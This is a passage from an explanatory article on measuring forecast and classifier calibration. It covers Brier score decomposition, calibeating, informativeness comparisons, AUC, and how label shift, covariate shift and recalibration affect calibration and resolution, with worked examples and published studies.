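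Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, found the same reversal in a real model. They took a popular image classifier and 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They used 10,000 of the photographs to adjust the model's probabilities and the other 40,000 to test them. Three of the adjustments were common ones:

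- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, which softens or sharpens all its probabilities together.
- Histogram binning replaces the probabilities in each bin with the observed frequency.
- Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from stated probabilities to frequencies.

The fourth was the *JUCAL* paper's trick of giving every prediction the model's average accuracy as its confidence. Chidambaram and Ge estimated that accuracy from the 10,000 photographs.

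| Adjustment | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | 0.241 |
| Same confidence for all | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 |

The trick wins easily on accuracy and ECE, but its Brier score is the worst of the five. This is Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors over all the classes. We can work out the score from the accuracy alone. When the model is right, the squared error is about 0.149², or 0.02. When it is wrong, the error is 0.851² for the predicted class plus almost 1 for the true class, or 1.72. Weighting these by 85.1% and 14.9% gives 0.275. Any classifier that is right 85.1% of the time would get this score after the same treatment, however well its original confidences separated easy photographs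 from hard ones. Part of the increase arises because Chidambaram and Ge split the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes, which also discards the probabilities the model originally gave those classes.

Chidambaram and Ge name several papers on calibration, each with at least 100 citations, that report only or mainly accuracy and calibration error. They don't dispute those papers' findings, but reporting results this way would make the trick look like the best method available. They recommend always reporting a proper score alongside the calibration error.

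### Calibeating

Foster and Hart's name for their way of separating sorting from numbers is "calibeating", which means beating a forecaster's Brier score by the amount of its miscalibration. It relies on the refinement score, the average variance of outcomes within the groups that a forecaster creates:

refinement score = Σ w q(1 − q) = uncertainty − resolution.

The Brier score is then the reliability term plus the refinement score, and lower is better for both. The refinement score is 0.21 for A and 0.15 for both B and C. A base-rate forecaster has the highest possible refinement score, b(1 − b), because it leaves all the cases in one group.

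Recognising a pattern lowers the refinement score. Foster and Hart's example is a climate where rain usually lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who notices this can group the days that follow one rainy day separately from the days that follow two. If it rains on 90% of the days in the first group and 10% in the second, the variance within each group is 0.09, whatever probabilities the forecaster assigns to them.

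The relabelling that turned C into B needed hindsight, but Foster and Hart showed how to do it day by day. They replace each day's forecast with the share of rainy days among all earlier days that had the same forecast. If C forecasts 100% for the 21st time and it rained on 12 of the previous 20 such days, the replacement is 60%. The first time a forecast appears, the replacement can be any number.

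After t days, the corrected forecasts have a Brier score no higher than

C's refinement score + k(ln t + 1)/t,

where k is the number of different probabilities that C uses. This holds for every sequence of outcomes and forecasts, even one that an opponent has chosen. To see why, take one group with outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each 1 or 0, and let mᵢ be the average of the first i. Foster and Hart use the identity

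Σ(xᵢ − mᵢ₋₁)² = Σ(xᵢ − mₙ)² + Σ(1/i)(xᵢ − mᵢ₋₁)².

The left side is the total squared error from announcing the running average. The first sum on the right is the error from announcing the final average, which nobody knows in advance. The last sum is the extra error from not knowing it. It can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is at most ln n + 1, so the extra error per day shrinks towards zero.

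C uses two probabilities, so the extra term is at most 0.016 after 1,000 days. If C keeps sorting as well as in the hundred questions, the corrected forecasts score at most 0.15 + 0.016 = 0.166, which is better than the base rate's 0.21. The correction doesn't help A, because A's forecasts form a single group and the corrected forecast is just the overall frequency of rain so far. Foster and Hart prove that the corrected score never falls below the original forecaster's refinement score, so the correction cannot create information. Scoring the corrected forecasts against the base rate therefore identifies A as uninformative without misclassifying C.

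The guarantee doesn't assume a stable climate, so it holds under any distribution shift over time, but the shift may make the refinement score a less useful benchmark. If rain used to follow C's "100%" on 90% of days and now follows it on 10%, the group mixes both periods and has a high variance, so matching its refinement score shows little skill. The procedure also requires forecasts that repeat and access to every outcome as it arrives.

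*Calibeating Made Simple* is one of three papers from 2026 that extend the method. It proves that calibeating is equivalent to the standard machine learning problem of doing almost as well over a series of rounds as the best single forecast chosen in hindsight. Any algorithm for that problem can be used for calibeating, as long as a separate copy runs for each probability the original forecaster uses. The paper also handles several forecasters at once, with a Brier score that approaches the lowest refinement score among them. The total penalty for adding forecasters grows only with the logarithm of their number, so a tester can include many.

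The other two papers concern how far the result depends on squared error. Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026), in *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, give one procedure that works simultaneously for a family of proper scores, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that success under one score doesn't guarantee success under another. In their example, two perfectly calibrated forecasters predict rain over ten days, five of them rainy. The first forecasts 20% on five days and 80% on the other five. The second forecasts 0% on two days, 100% on two and 50% on six. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but the first is very slightly better under the spherical score, another proper score.

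Which of two forecasters is more informative may therefore depend on the score. Comparisons with the base rate are safer. Foster and Hart prove that splitting groups more finely never worsens the refinement score under any proper score, and a base-rate forecaster puts every case in a single group, which is the coarsest possible grouping. No proper score can therefore rank the base-rate forecaster above a calibrated forecaster who sorts cases into more than one group.

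### What forecasts are worth to people who act on them

The disagreement between scores reflects differences between the people who use forecasts. For example, a trader might have to buy or sell, at a fixed price, a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The trader buys when the forecast is above the price and sells when it is below. At a price of 0.3, someone who relies on A has no reason to prefer either side and earns zero on average. Someone who relies on B buys on the 40 questions with a forecast of 0.6, gaining 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 on average, and sells on the other 60, gaining 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 on average. Across all 100 questions, the average gain is 0.24.

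| Forecaster | Price 0.3 | Price 0.8 | Average over all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| B: 0.6 or 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C: 1 or 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

At a price of 0.8, followers of A and B both sell every ticket, so B's information makes no difference. C's followers still buy 40 tickets and lose 0.2 on each.

The last column is the Brier score in another form. A trader who knew every outcome would earn 0.50 on average over all prices between 0 and 1, and the three averages fall short of that by 0.21, 0.15 and 0.22. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends plotting this shortfall at each price as a Murphy curve. The area under the curve is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's everywhere, every decision-maker does at least as well with the first forecaster.

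Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, turn this comparison into a single number. They consider every decision problem in which someone takes the forecast at face value and chooses an action, and each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. The "informativeness gap" of one forecaster over another is the largest advantage in average payoff that the first gives in any such problem. For a yes-or-no event, their formula for the gap amounts to checking the ticket trade at every price. B's gap over A is 0.24, at a price of 0.3, and A's gap over B is zero.

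In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell called one source of information more informative than another if every decision-maker does at least as well with it. For calibrated forecasters, A has a gap of zero over B exactly when B is at least as informative as A in Blackwell's sense. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, the two medical systems with equal resolution each suited a different doctor, so each has a positive gap over the other. A calibrated base-rate forecaster is at the bottom of Blackwell's ordering, because everyone who relies on it could do as well with any other calibrated forecaster of the same events.

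A miscalibrated forecast can also be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one. Feng and colleagues imagine a town where it rains on half of all days and compare a constant forecast of 50% with a slightly miscalibrated alternative. The alternative is 100% on 99% of the rainy days and 0% on 99% of the dry ones. On the remaining days it is 49% or 51%, but these are swapped, so it rains on 51% of the days given a 49% forecast and on 49% of the days given a 51% forecast. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated and the alternative isn't, but every decision-maker does at least as well with the alternative.

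They then describe a forecaster who says 99% before every rainy day and 1% before every dry day. They write that some decision-makers would do better with the constant 50%, but with these numbers none would. At any price between 0.01 and 0.99, a trader who follows this forecaster profits every day. At more extreme prices, the trader makes the same choice as someone relying on 50%. The constant forecast's gap is therefore zero by their formula.

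Their point does hold for overconfident forecasters. Suppose one says 0% or 100% every day and is wrong once in a hundred days. At a ticket price of 0.995, a follower buys on the "100%" days and loses slightly on those days on average, but earns 0.490 a day overall. Someone who relies on a constant 50% forecast always sells and earns 0.495 a day. C's followers fall further behind in the same way, earning 0.34 against 0.50 at a price of 0.8.

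A tester can therefore use the gap in both directions. The base rate's gap over a forecaster, which researchers call U-calibration, is the most that anyone could lose by trusting the forecaster instead of the base rate. It is zero for A and B but positive for C. The forecaster's gap over the base rate is the most that anyone could gain from that choice. It is zero for every forecaster without resolution, calibrated or not, because if the event is equally likely after every forecast, nobody can do better than by acting on the base rate.

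### What calibration does guarantee

Calibration has a strong defence in the same terms. Foster and Hart define regret as the most that a decision-maker could have gained by using the same forecasts differently. At a price of 0.8, C's followers have a regret of 0.16, because they would have earned 0.50 by treating every "100%" as 60% and selling every ticket. Foster and Hart prove that regret in any decision problem equals miscalibration, measured by the proper score that corresponds to the problem. People who take calibrated forecasts at face value therefore have no regret, whatever their (bounded) payoffs, so they don't need to study the forecaster's record or correct the numbers.

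Calibrated forecasts also let people predict average results before they see any outcomes. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an article on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the example of an image classifier with a stated 60% chance of being right on half of its images and 40% on the rest. If these figures are calibrated, its overall accuracy is 50%, and its owner can decide whether that is good enough without checking any images. Similarly, a lender can use calibrated chances of default to set a cut-off for loans.

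A base-rate forecaster provides both benefits. Its forecast never changes, so its followers always take the same action, and they have no regret because no other way of using the forecast would earn them more. Foster and Hart define the decision value of a set of forecasts as the most that anyone could earn from it. At a ticket price of 0.3, the decision value is 0 for A and 0.24 for B. Regret is the part of this value that a follower fails to earn, and it is zero for both.

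The guarantee also assumes that the decision-maker knows only the forecast. Jessica Hullman notes on a statistics blog that people usually keep a human expert in the process because the expert may know something the model doesn't. A doctor who has spoken to the patient may do better by departing from a calibrated probability than by following it.

Foster and Hart's ten-day example shows how much a calibrated forecaster can leave out. On the six days when the second forecaster says 50%, it never rains if the first says 20% and always rains if the first says 80%. Someone who saw both forecasts could have predicted all ten days correctly. Following the second forecaster alone involves no ordinary regret, but it ignores the first one's information. Foster and Hart's stronger standard, "complete calibeating", requires calibration within every combination of the two forecasters' groups, much as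 cross-calibration does. They prove that a forecaster who meets it leaves no regret and makes the other's forecasts unnecessary for any decision.

### What ranking measures add and miss

Another way to isolate sorting is to look only at the order of the forecasts. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve does this by turning the forecasts into yes-or-no predictions at every possible threshold. For each threshold, it plots the share of events correctly predicted against the share of non-events that were false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half.

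A base-rate forecaster ties every comparison between an event and a non-event, so its AUC is 0.5. B and C both get 0.79. An event is in the high group with probability 24/30 and a non-event is in the low group with probability 54/70, so the event gets the higher forecast with probability 0.62, and half the probability of a tie adds 0.17. In the conclave, the discerning forecaster's AUC is 0.98. Chidambaram and Ge note that AUC would also detect their trick, because a constant confidence can't rank a model's correct answers above its mistakes.

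AUC can reveal information that barely affects the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.31 for all 30 events in the hundred questions and 0.30 for all 70 non-events. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but the Brier score is 0.206, barely better than A's 0.21. Anyone who discovered the pattern could replace 0.31 with 1 and 0.30 with 0 and make no errors.

However, AUC ignores calibration completely. Any change that preserves the order of the forecasts leaves it the same, so B and C have the same AUC. Dimitriadis and colleagues give a real example from forecasts of whether a solar flare would occur the next day in 2016 and 2017. Of the four forecasters, the Korean Space Weather Agency was the worst at separating flare days from quiet ones. Trinity College Dublin separated them better but overpredicted flares, and its Brier score was worse than the Korean agency's, at 0.193 against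 0.184. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was best on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.144.

AUC also differs from resolution in how it treats reversed forecasts. A perfectly reversed forecaster has maximum resolution but an AUC of 0. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a version of Murphy's formula that is closer to AUC in this respect. They merge neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequencies rise with the stated probabilities, then measure information from the merged groups. A forecaster with a reversed ranking then gets no credit, and the result no longer depends on the analyst's choice of bins.

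Good ranking is enough only when the user has outcomes to learn from. In another example from the ICLR Blogposts article, a classifier is right on 80% of the images in one half of its data and 20% in the other, and its owner wants to send doubtful images to a human. If its stated confidence is 50% on every image, it is calibrated but useless for this purpose. If its confidence is 90% on the easier half and 70% on the harder half, it is overconfident but ranks the halves correctly. An owner with some labelled images can learn to set the cut-off between 70% and 90%, which keeps only the easier half, where accuracy is 80%. An owner who has no labels and wants 80% accuracy would see an average confidence of 80%, keep every image, and get 50% accuracy.

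## How distribution shift changes calibration and information

Models that were calibrated on their training cases are often miscalibrated on new ones, but their forecasts aren't necessarily less informative. Under label shift, every forecast can be wrong even though the model still sorts cases as well as before. Covariate shift can make forecasts less informative, even if each one remains correct, by removing most of the cases that the model could tell apart.

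### Forecaster B under label shift

In the hundred-question example, forecaster B gives 0.6 on 40 questions and 0.1 on the other 60. The 0.6 group contains 24 of the 30 events (80%) and 16 of the 70 non-events (about 23%). Label shift changes the base rate but not these two percentages, because cases with the same outcome look the same as they did before.

Suppose the base rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5. In an average set of 100 new questions, the 0.6 group contains 40 of the 50 events and 11.4 of the 50 non-events, so the event happens 78% of the time. The 0.1 group contains 10 events and 38.6 non-events, so the event happens 21% of the time. Both of B's forecasts are now too low:

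reliability term = 0.514 × (0.6 − 0.778)² + 0.486 × (0.1 − 0.206)² = 0.022

resolution = 0.514 × (0.778 − 0.5)² + 0.486 × (0.206 − 0.5)² = 0.082.

B is no longer calibrated, but its resolution has risen from 0.06 to 0.082. With uncertainty at 0.25, B's Brier score is 0.19. Forecaster A, who still says 0.3 every time, has a reliability term of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.29. B also beats a forecaster who knows the new base rate, always says 0.5, and scores 0.25.

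A fall in the base rate hurts B's score more. If the base rate drops to 0.1, B's reliability term rises to 0.033 and its resolution falls to 0.013. B then scores 0.11, while always forecasting the new base rate scores 0.09. B's AUC is still 0.79, because label shift doesn't change the chance that a random event has a higher forecast than a random non-event. After a shift, a forecaster can therefore score worse than a constant forecast of the new base rate and still provide plenty of information.

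### Forecaster B under covariate shift

Suppose instead that the mix of questions changes. Only 10% of the new questions belong in B's 0.6 group, but 60% of that group still resolve yes, and 10% of the rest still do. The base rate falls to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. B stays perfectly calibrated, but its resolution falls to 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.15)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.15)² = 0.0225. Uncertainty is now 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so B's skill score drops from 0.29 to 0.18.

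| | Original questions | Label shift up | Label shift down | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| B's reliability term | 0 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0 |
| B's resolution | 0.06 | 0.082 | 0.013 | 0.0225 |
| B's Brier score | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.105 |
| B's skill score against the current base rate | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| B's AUC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
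| Brier score of A, who still says 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Raw Brier scores are misleading here because B's score improves under covariate shift, from 0.15 to 0.105, even though B separates the new questions less well. The improvement comes entirely from the fall in uncertainty. If the 0.6 group disappeared, B would forecast 0.1 every time and still be calibrated, but it would be a base-rate forecaster. How informative a forecaster is therefore depends on the questions as well as on the forecaster.

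This covariate shift also lets a calibration test separate A from B, which it could not do on the original questions. A's forecast of 0.3 is now twice the base rate, so its reliability term is 0.0225, while B's is still zero. If the mix of questions had changed without changing the base rate, A would have stayed calibrated too, and the test still could not separate them.

B stays calibrated because all the questions within each group have the same chance of resolving yes. Suppose instead that the 0.6 group contains equal numbers of two types of question, one with an 80% chance and one with a 40% chance, and B forecasts 0.6 for both. That forecast is right on average. If the next set of questions contains only the 40% type, B still forecasts 0.6, but only 40% of the questions resolve yes on average. This is still covariate shift, because no question's chance has changed, but B is no longer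 calibrated.

A calibrated forecaster stays calibrated under covariate shift if each forecast equals the true probability given all the visible features of the case, or if the mix of cases that receive each forecast stays the same. Neither condition is guaranteed when a neural network is given images unlike any in its training data.

### Corrupted images and scrambled adverts

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the founding large-scale comparison of calibration under shift. They trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly damaged versions of it. For ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities, which gave 80 shifted test sets for each collection. They also rotated and moved handwritten digits, and randomly replaced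 entries in 37 million records of online adverts from the company Criteo.

They compared an ordinary network with temperature scaling, dropout, an ensemble and variational inference, which are all meant to give better probabilities. They fitted temperature scaling on unshifted data. Dropout switches off random parts of a network and averages the results of many runs. The ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights. They also tried versions of dropout and variational inference that affect only the network's last layer.

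The table gives results for CIFAR-10 across the corrupted test sets. Ovadia and colleagues didn't test a base-rate forecaster, but we can calculate its results. The ten classes are equally common, so the forecaster gives each class a probability of 10%, and its Brier score, summed over the classes, is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90.

| Method | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median | Brier score, upper quartile |
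|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.633 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its label, so the base-rate forecaster has an ECE of zero, the best possible score, on all 80 corrupted sets. Ovadia and colleagues write that predicting the overall class frequencies for every case yields "perfectly calibrated but uninformative predictions". They say they include the ECE because it is popular, and they report the Brier score and the logarithmic score alongside it.

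The networks have better Brier scores than the base-rate forecaster. At the upper quartile, where the damage is severe, the skill score is 0.17 for the single network and 0.36 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, where the base-rate forecaster's Brier score is 0.999, the skill scores are 0.09 and 0.16. The skill score is the difference between resolution and the reliability term, divided by uncertainty. Because the reliability term is never negative, resolution must be at least this large a share of uncertainty, so the networks were still informative despite being badly miscalibrated.

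The networks' forecasts also lost information. Accuracy fell with every method as the corruption grew stronger. The charts for blurred images show the reliability term on a much smaller scale than resolution, which suggests that most of the worsening in the Brier score there came from lost resolution. Blur removes detail that the networks need to tell the classes apart, and adjusting their probabilities cannot restore it.

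The adverts gave a different result. About a quarter of the records were clicks, so a base-rate forecaster would score about 0.38 on the same summed version of the Brier score. At the upper quartile of damage, every method scored worse than that, with the best at 0.393 and the single network at 0.409. But most of the deterioration was in the reliability term. The networks kept making confident forecasts from entries that had become meaningless. Their failure to beat the base rate is therefore not good evidence that they had stopped separating clicks from non-clicks.

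Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted and slightly shifted images, but its advantage shrank as the images became more corrupted. Across the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, its ECE had a lower quartile of 0.022 and an upper quartile of 0.180. A temperature that corrects the overconfidence on clean images is too low for badly blurred ones. On the adverts, temperature scaling made the forecasts worse, with a median Brier score of 0.391 against 0.385 for the uncorrected network.

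Ensembles did best overall. When the ten networks' forecasts for an image differ, their average is less extreme than most of the individual forecasts, so the ensemble becomes less confident on unfamiliar images without anyone having to measure the shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, so the advantage did not come from size alone. However, variational inference did best on the shifted digits despite having the lowest accuracy on the ordinary ones, and on the adverts the ensemble's resolution fell faster than any other method's.

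None of the methods worked well on inputs from classes absent from their training data. In a test on DNA sequences, classifiers trained on ten types of bacteria also received sequences from 60 others. Even the best method was right on less than 65% of the sequences it classified with at least 90% confidence.

### Realistic shifts and foundation models

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more natural shifts. These included mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples stained by different protocols, wildlife photographs from new locations, and drawings in place of photographs. Some models started from random weights. The others were foundation models, large networks already trained on broad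 collections of images, which the researchers fine-tuned for each task.

The fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than the models trained from scratch, with every recalibration method tested. The difference was clear in the ECE and larger in the Brier score, which also reflected better classification. Roschewitz and colleagues compared models of different sizes and attributed the advantage to pretraining, not the number of parameters. Because classification improved along with calibration, the fine-tuned models' forecasts were probably also more informative about the shifted images, although the researchers did not split the Brier score into its components.

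Fine-tuned models still needed recalibration, and the best methods were the same as for models trained from scratch. The most effective was to fit the temperature on ordinary examples plus about 10% as many photographs of textures unrelated to the task, such as fabric or bark. No class fits these photographs, so including them raises the fitted temperature, which makes predictions less confident. This worked even for mammograms and chest X-rays. On six of the eight tasks, it gave the fine-tuned models the best average calibration over shifted and unshifted data.

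When the probabilities were left uncorrected, training with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for models trained from scratch, and on six for fine-tuned models. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and raises the other targets slightly above 0. Entropy regularisation penalises confident predictions directly.

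All of these methods make a model less confident, and they often worsened calibration on unshifted data, where lower confidence was unnecessary. Lowering confidence as far as possible gives every class the same probability, which is the base-rate forecast when classes are equally common. A method could therefore improve ECE under shift by making forecasts less informative. That is unlikely to have happened here, because the recommended methods also improved the Brier score, and temperature scaling never changes which class gets the highest probability.

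Ensembles of three models further improved calibration on both shifted and unshifted data, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results in the study. Under shift, the ensembles worked best when the researchers recalibrated each member before averaging. Adding the texture photographs at that stage often made calibration worse. Averaging alone made the forecasts more cautious, and adding the photographs probably made them too cautious.

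### Shift over time in lending and medicine

Loan records give a real example close to forecaster B's label shift. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on loans that the American company LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked borrowers as well as before, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.65 on the 2013 loans and 0.62 to 0.66 on the 2016 loans. But they were miscalibrated on the 2016 loans, with ECEs of 0.07 to 0.08.

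The models' Brier scores rose by 0.047 to 0.049, almost entirely because the default rate was higher. The uncertainty term alone rose by 0.047, from 0.156 × 0.844 = 0.132 to 0.233 × 0.767 = 0.179. The model that did best on the 2013 loans had a skill score of only 0.04 on those loans, and 0.02 on the 2016 loans when measured against the 2016 default rate. A random forest did slightly worse on the 2016 loans than predicting that default rate for every loan, with a Brier score of 0.180 against 0.179, even though its AUC had risen slightly.

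Shoeibi and colleagues then multiplied every borrower's predicted odds of default by a single factor, chosen to make the average forecast match the 2016 default rate. This removed 64% to 93% of the ECE. Models trained on 2016 loans had AUCs only 0.008 to 0.016 higher than the old ones, so training on newer data improved the ranking of borrowers only slightly. The cause of the higher default rate is unclear. The public records exclude loans that were still open, so early defaults may be overrepresented among the 2016 loans.

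Under distribution shift, health prediction models often keep ranking patients equally well while their calibration gets worse. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes seven models of kidney injury that did this over nine years. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, a model of severe tooth loss built on a 2016 American health survey had an AUC of 0.864 that year and 0.850 in 2024. Its ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.035, and by 2024 only 79 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. On a different national survey, its AUC was 0.868, but 135 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted.

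Forecasts may need only a correction to their overall level even when the links between individual risk factors and outcomes change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 links with death differed significantly between periods, which is evidence of concept shift. But these changes partly cancelled out, so a model built on earlier patients still ranked later ones well. Its main fault was that it predicted too many deaths.

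Other models do lose information. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four prediction systems in a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months without any changes to the models. The table compares their performance before deployment with that from the seventh month onwards. The calibration slope is 1 when the forecasts are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

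| System | Prediction | AUC before | AUC after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within a day | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C | Diagnosis from laboratory results | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D | Bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration failed first in systems A and B. In its first six months of use, system A's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. But calibration is a poor guide to lost information. System D's slope deteriorated less than any other system's, yet its AUC fell the most.

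The share of patients with the outcome barely changed (for system A it stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%), so a changing base rate doesn't explain these results well. The decline in calibration was associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the system made its forecast, and had little association with changes in patient demographics. Missing inputs can reduce both calibration and information, because the system has less data to use and doesn't lower its confidence to match.

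Calibration doesn't always decline steadily over time. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested three models that predict ad clicks over a few days. With one training cutoff date, all three predicted too few clicks on a Sunday and Monday and too many on the Wednesday. A correction based on Monday's errors would have made Wednesday's forecasts worse.

### Correcting forecasts after a label shift

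If the new base rate is known, label shift is easy to correct. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write the correction as a multiplication of odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The new odds are

old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate).

When B's base rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, its odds rise from 3/7 to 1, so the odds of each forecast must be multiplied by 7/3. B's forecast of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which become 3.5, or a probability of 0.78. Its forecast of 0.1 has odds of 1/9, which become 0.26, or a probability of 0.21. These corrected forecasts equal the frequencies in the two groups after the shift. The correction reduces B's reliability term to zero and its Brier score from 0.19 to 0.168.

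The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of an event given the evidence equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio of how likely the evidence is when the event happens to how likely it is when the event doesn't. Label shift changes the base rate but not this ratio. The correction is exact only if the original forecasts were calibrated on the old cases.

The same correction turns A's 0.3 into 0.5. A is then calibrated as well, with a Brier score of 0.25, and we can't tell it from B with a calibration test. Whenever a shift makes A miscalibrated, updating its base rate makes it calibrated again.

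The label-shift correction does harm if the shift is of another kind. In the covariate-shift example, the base rate fell from 0.3 to 0.15, but B's forecasts were still calibrated. Someone who saw only the lower base rate and assumed label shift would change B's forecasts of 0.6 to 0.38 and those of 0.1 to 0.04, which would raise B's reliability term from zero to 0.008.

### Why recalibration cannot add information

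Recalibration only relabels a forecaster's groups, so it can merge them but can't split them. If two groups have shares w₁ and w₂ of the cases and frequencies q₁ and q₂, merging them reduces resolution by

w₁w₂(q₁ − q₂)² ÷ (w₁ + w₂).

This loss is never negative, and it is zero only when the groups have the same frequency, in which case separating them gave no information. Merging B's two groups removes 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.06, which is all of B's resolution.

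Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, prove a general version. A recalibrated forecaster's extra squared error, compared with the best possible relabelling of the original forecasts, is its remaining miscalibration plus the resolution lost. A correction loses no resolution if it never gives two different forecasts the same new value, and the odds correction for label shift meets this condition.

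Their simulation shows the trade-off in practice. They generated 1,000 labelled cases, half of them events, and then 100 from a new population in which a tenth were events. They recalibrated by histogram binning. The last row of the table, for a forecaster who always predicts the new base rate, follows from their figures.

| Correction | Remaining miscalibration | Resolution lost | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
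| Binning on the old cases | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| Binning on the 100 new cases | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Label-shift correction alone | 0.026 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Binning on the old cases, then label-shift correction | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| New base rate for every case | 0 | 0.081 | 0.090 |

Binning on the new cases nearly eliminated miscalibration but doubled the Brier score compared with binning on the old ones. Sun and colleagues had only 100 labelled cases, enough for only four or five bins. These bins merged forecasts that had been usefully different, which removed about 60% of the available resolution. The combined method did best because it used the old cases to learn the shape of the correction and the new ones only to estimate the base rate, which takes far less data.

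Recalibration can greatly reduce resolution even without a shift. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) rechecked a comparison by Gupta and Ramdas that had ranked one form of histogram binning best for calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this method cut the average reliability term of seven classifiers from 0.039 to 0.003, but it also cut resolution from 0.702 to 0.128 and accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. The uncertainty term was 0.99. Smoothed isotonic regression, which joins the flat steps of the ordinary version with sloping lines, kept resolution at 0.70 and slightly improved the Brier score.

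Repeated recalibration of a deployed model has similar limits. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on surgery at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and followed them until 2023, through more than 1.5 million further operations. Software recalibrated each model when its calibration worsened, between two and six times in total. This kept the predictions of death and pneumonia calibrated but didn't restore their accuracy, while for predictions of hospital readmission it restored both calibration and accuracy. Accuracy here depends on a fixed cut-off, so recalibration can raise it by moving patients' predictions to the correct side of the cut-off without improving how the model ranks patients.

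A correction can add information if it uses something besides the original forecast. For example, a hospital could apply different corrections to patients with and without a recent blood test. Patients who had the same original forecast could then get different ones, so the result is in effect a new forecaster. Updating a base rate over time also adds information, but only about differences between periods. Suppose A forecasts 0.3 for every question in a year when the base rate is 0.3, and 0.5 for every question in a year when it is 0.5. If both years have the same number of questions, A's resolution over the two years is 0.01, yet A still can't separate any two questions from the same year. Testers who want to know whether a forecaster can tell individual cases apart should therefore measure resolution within each period.

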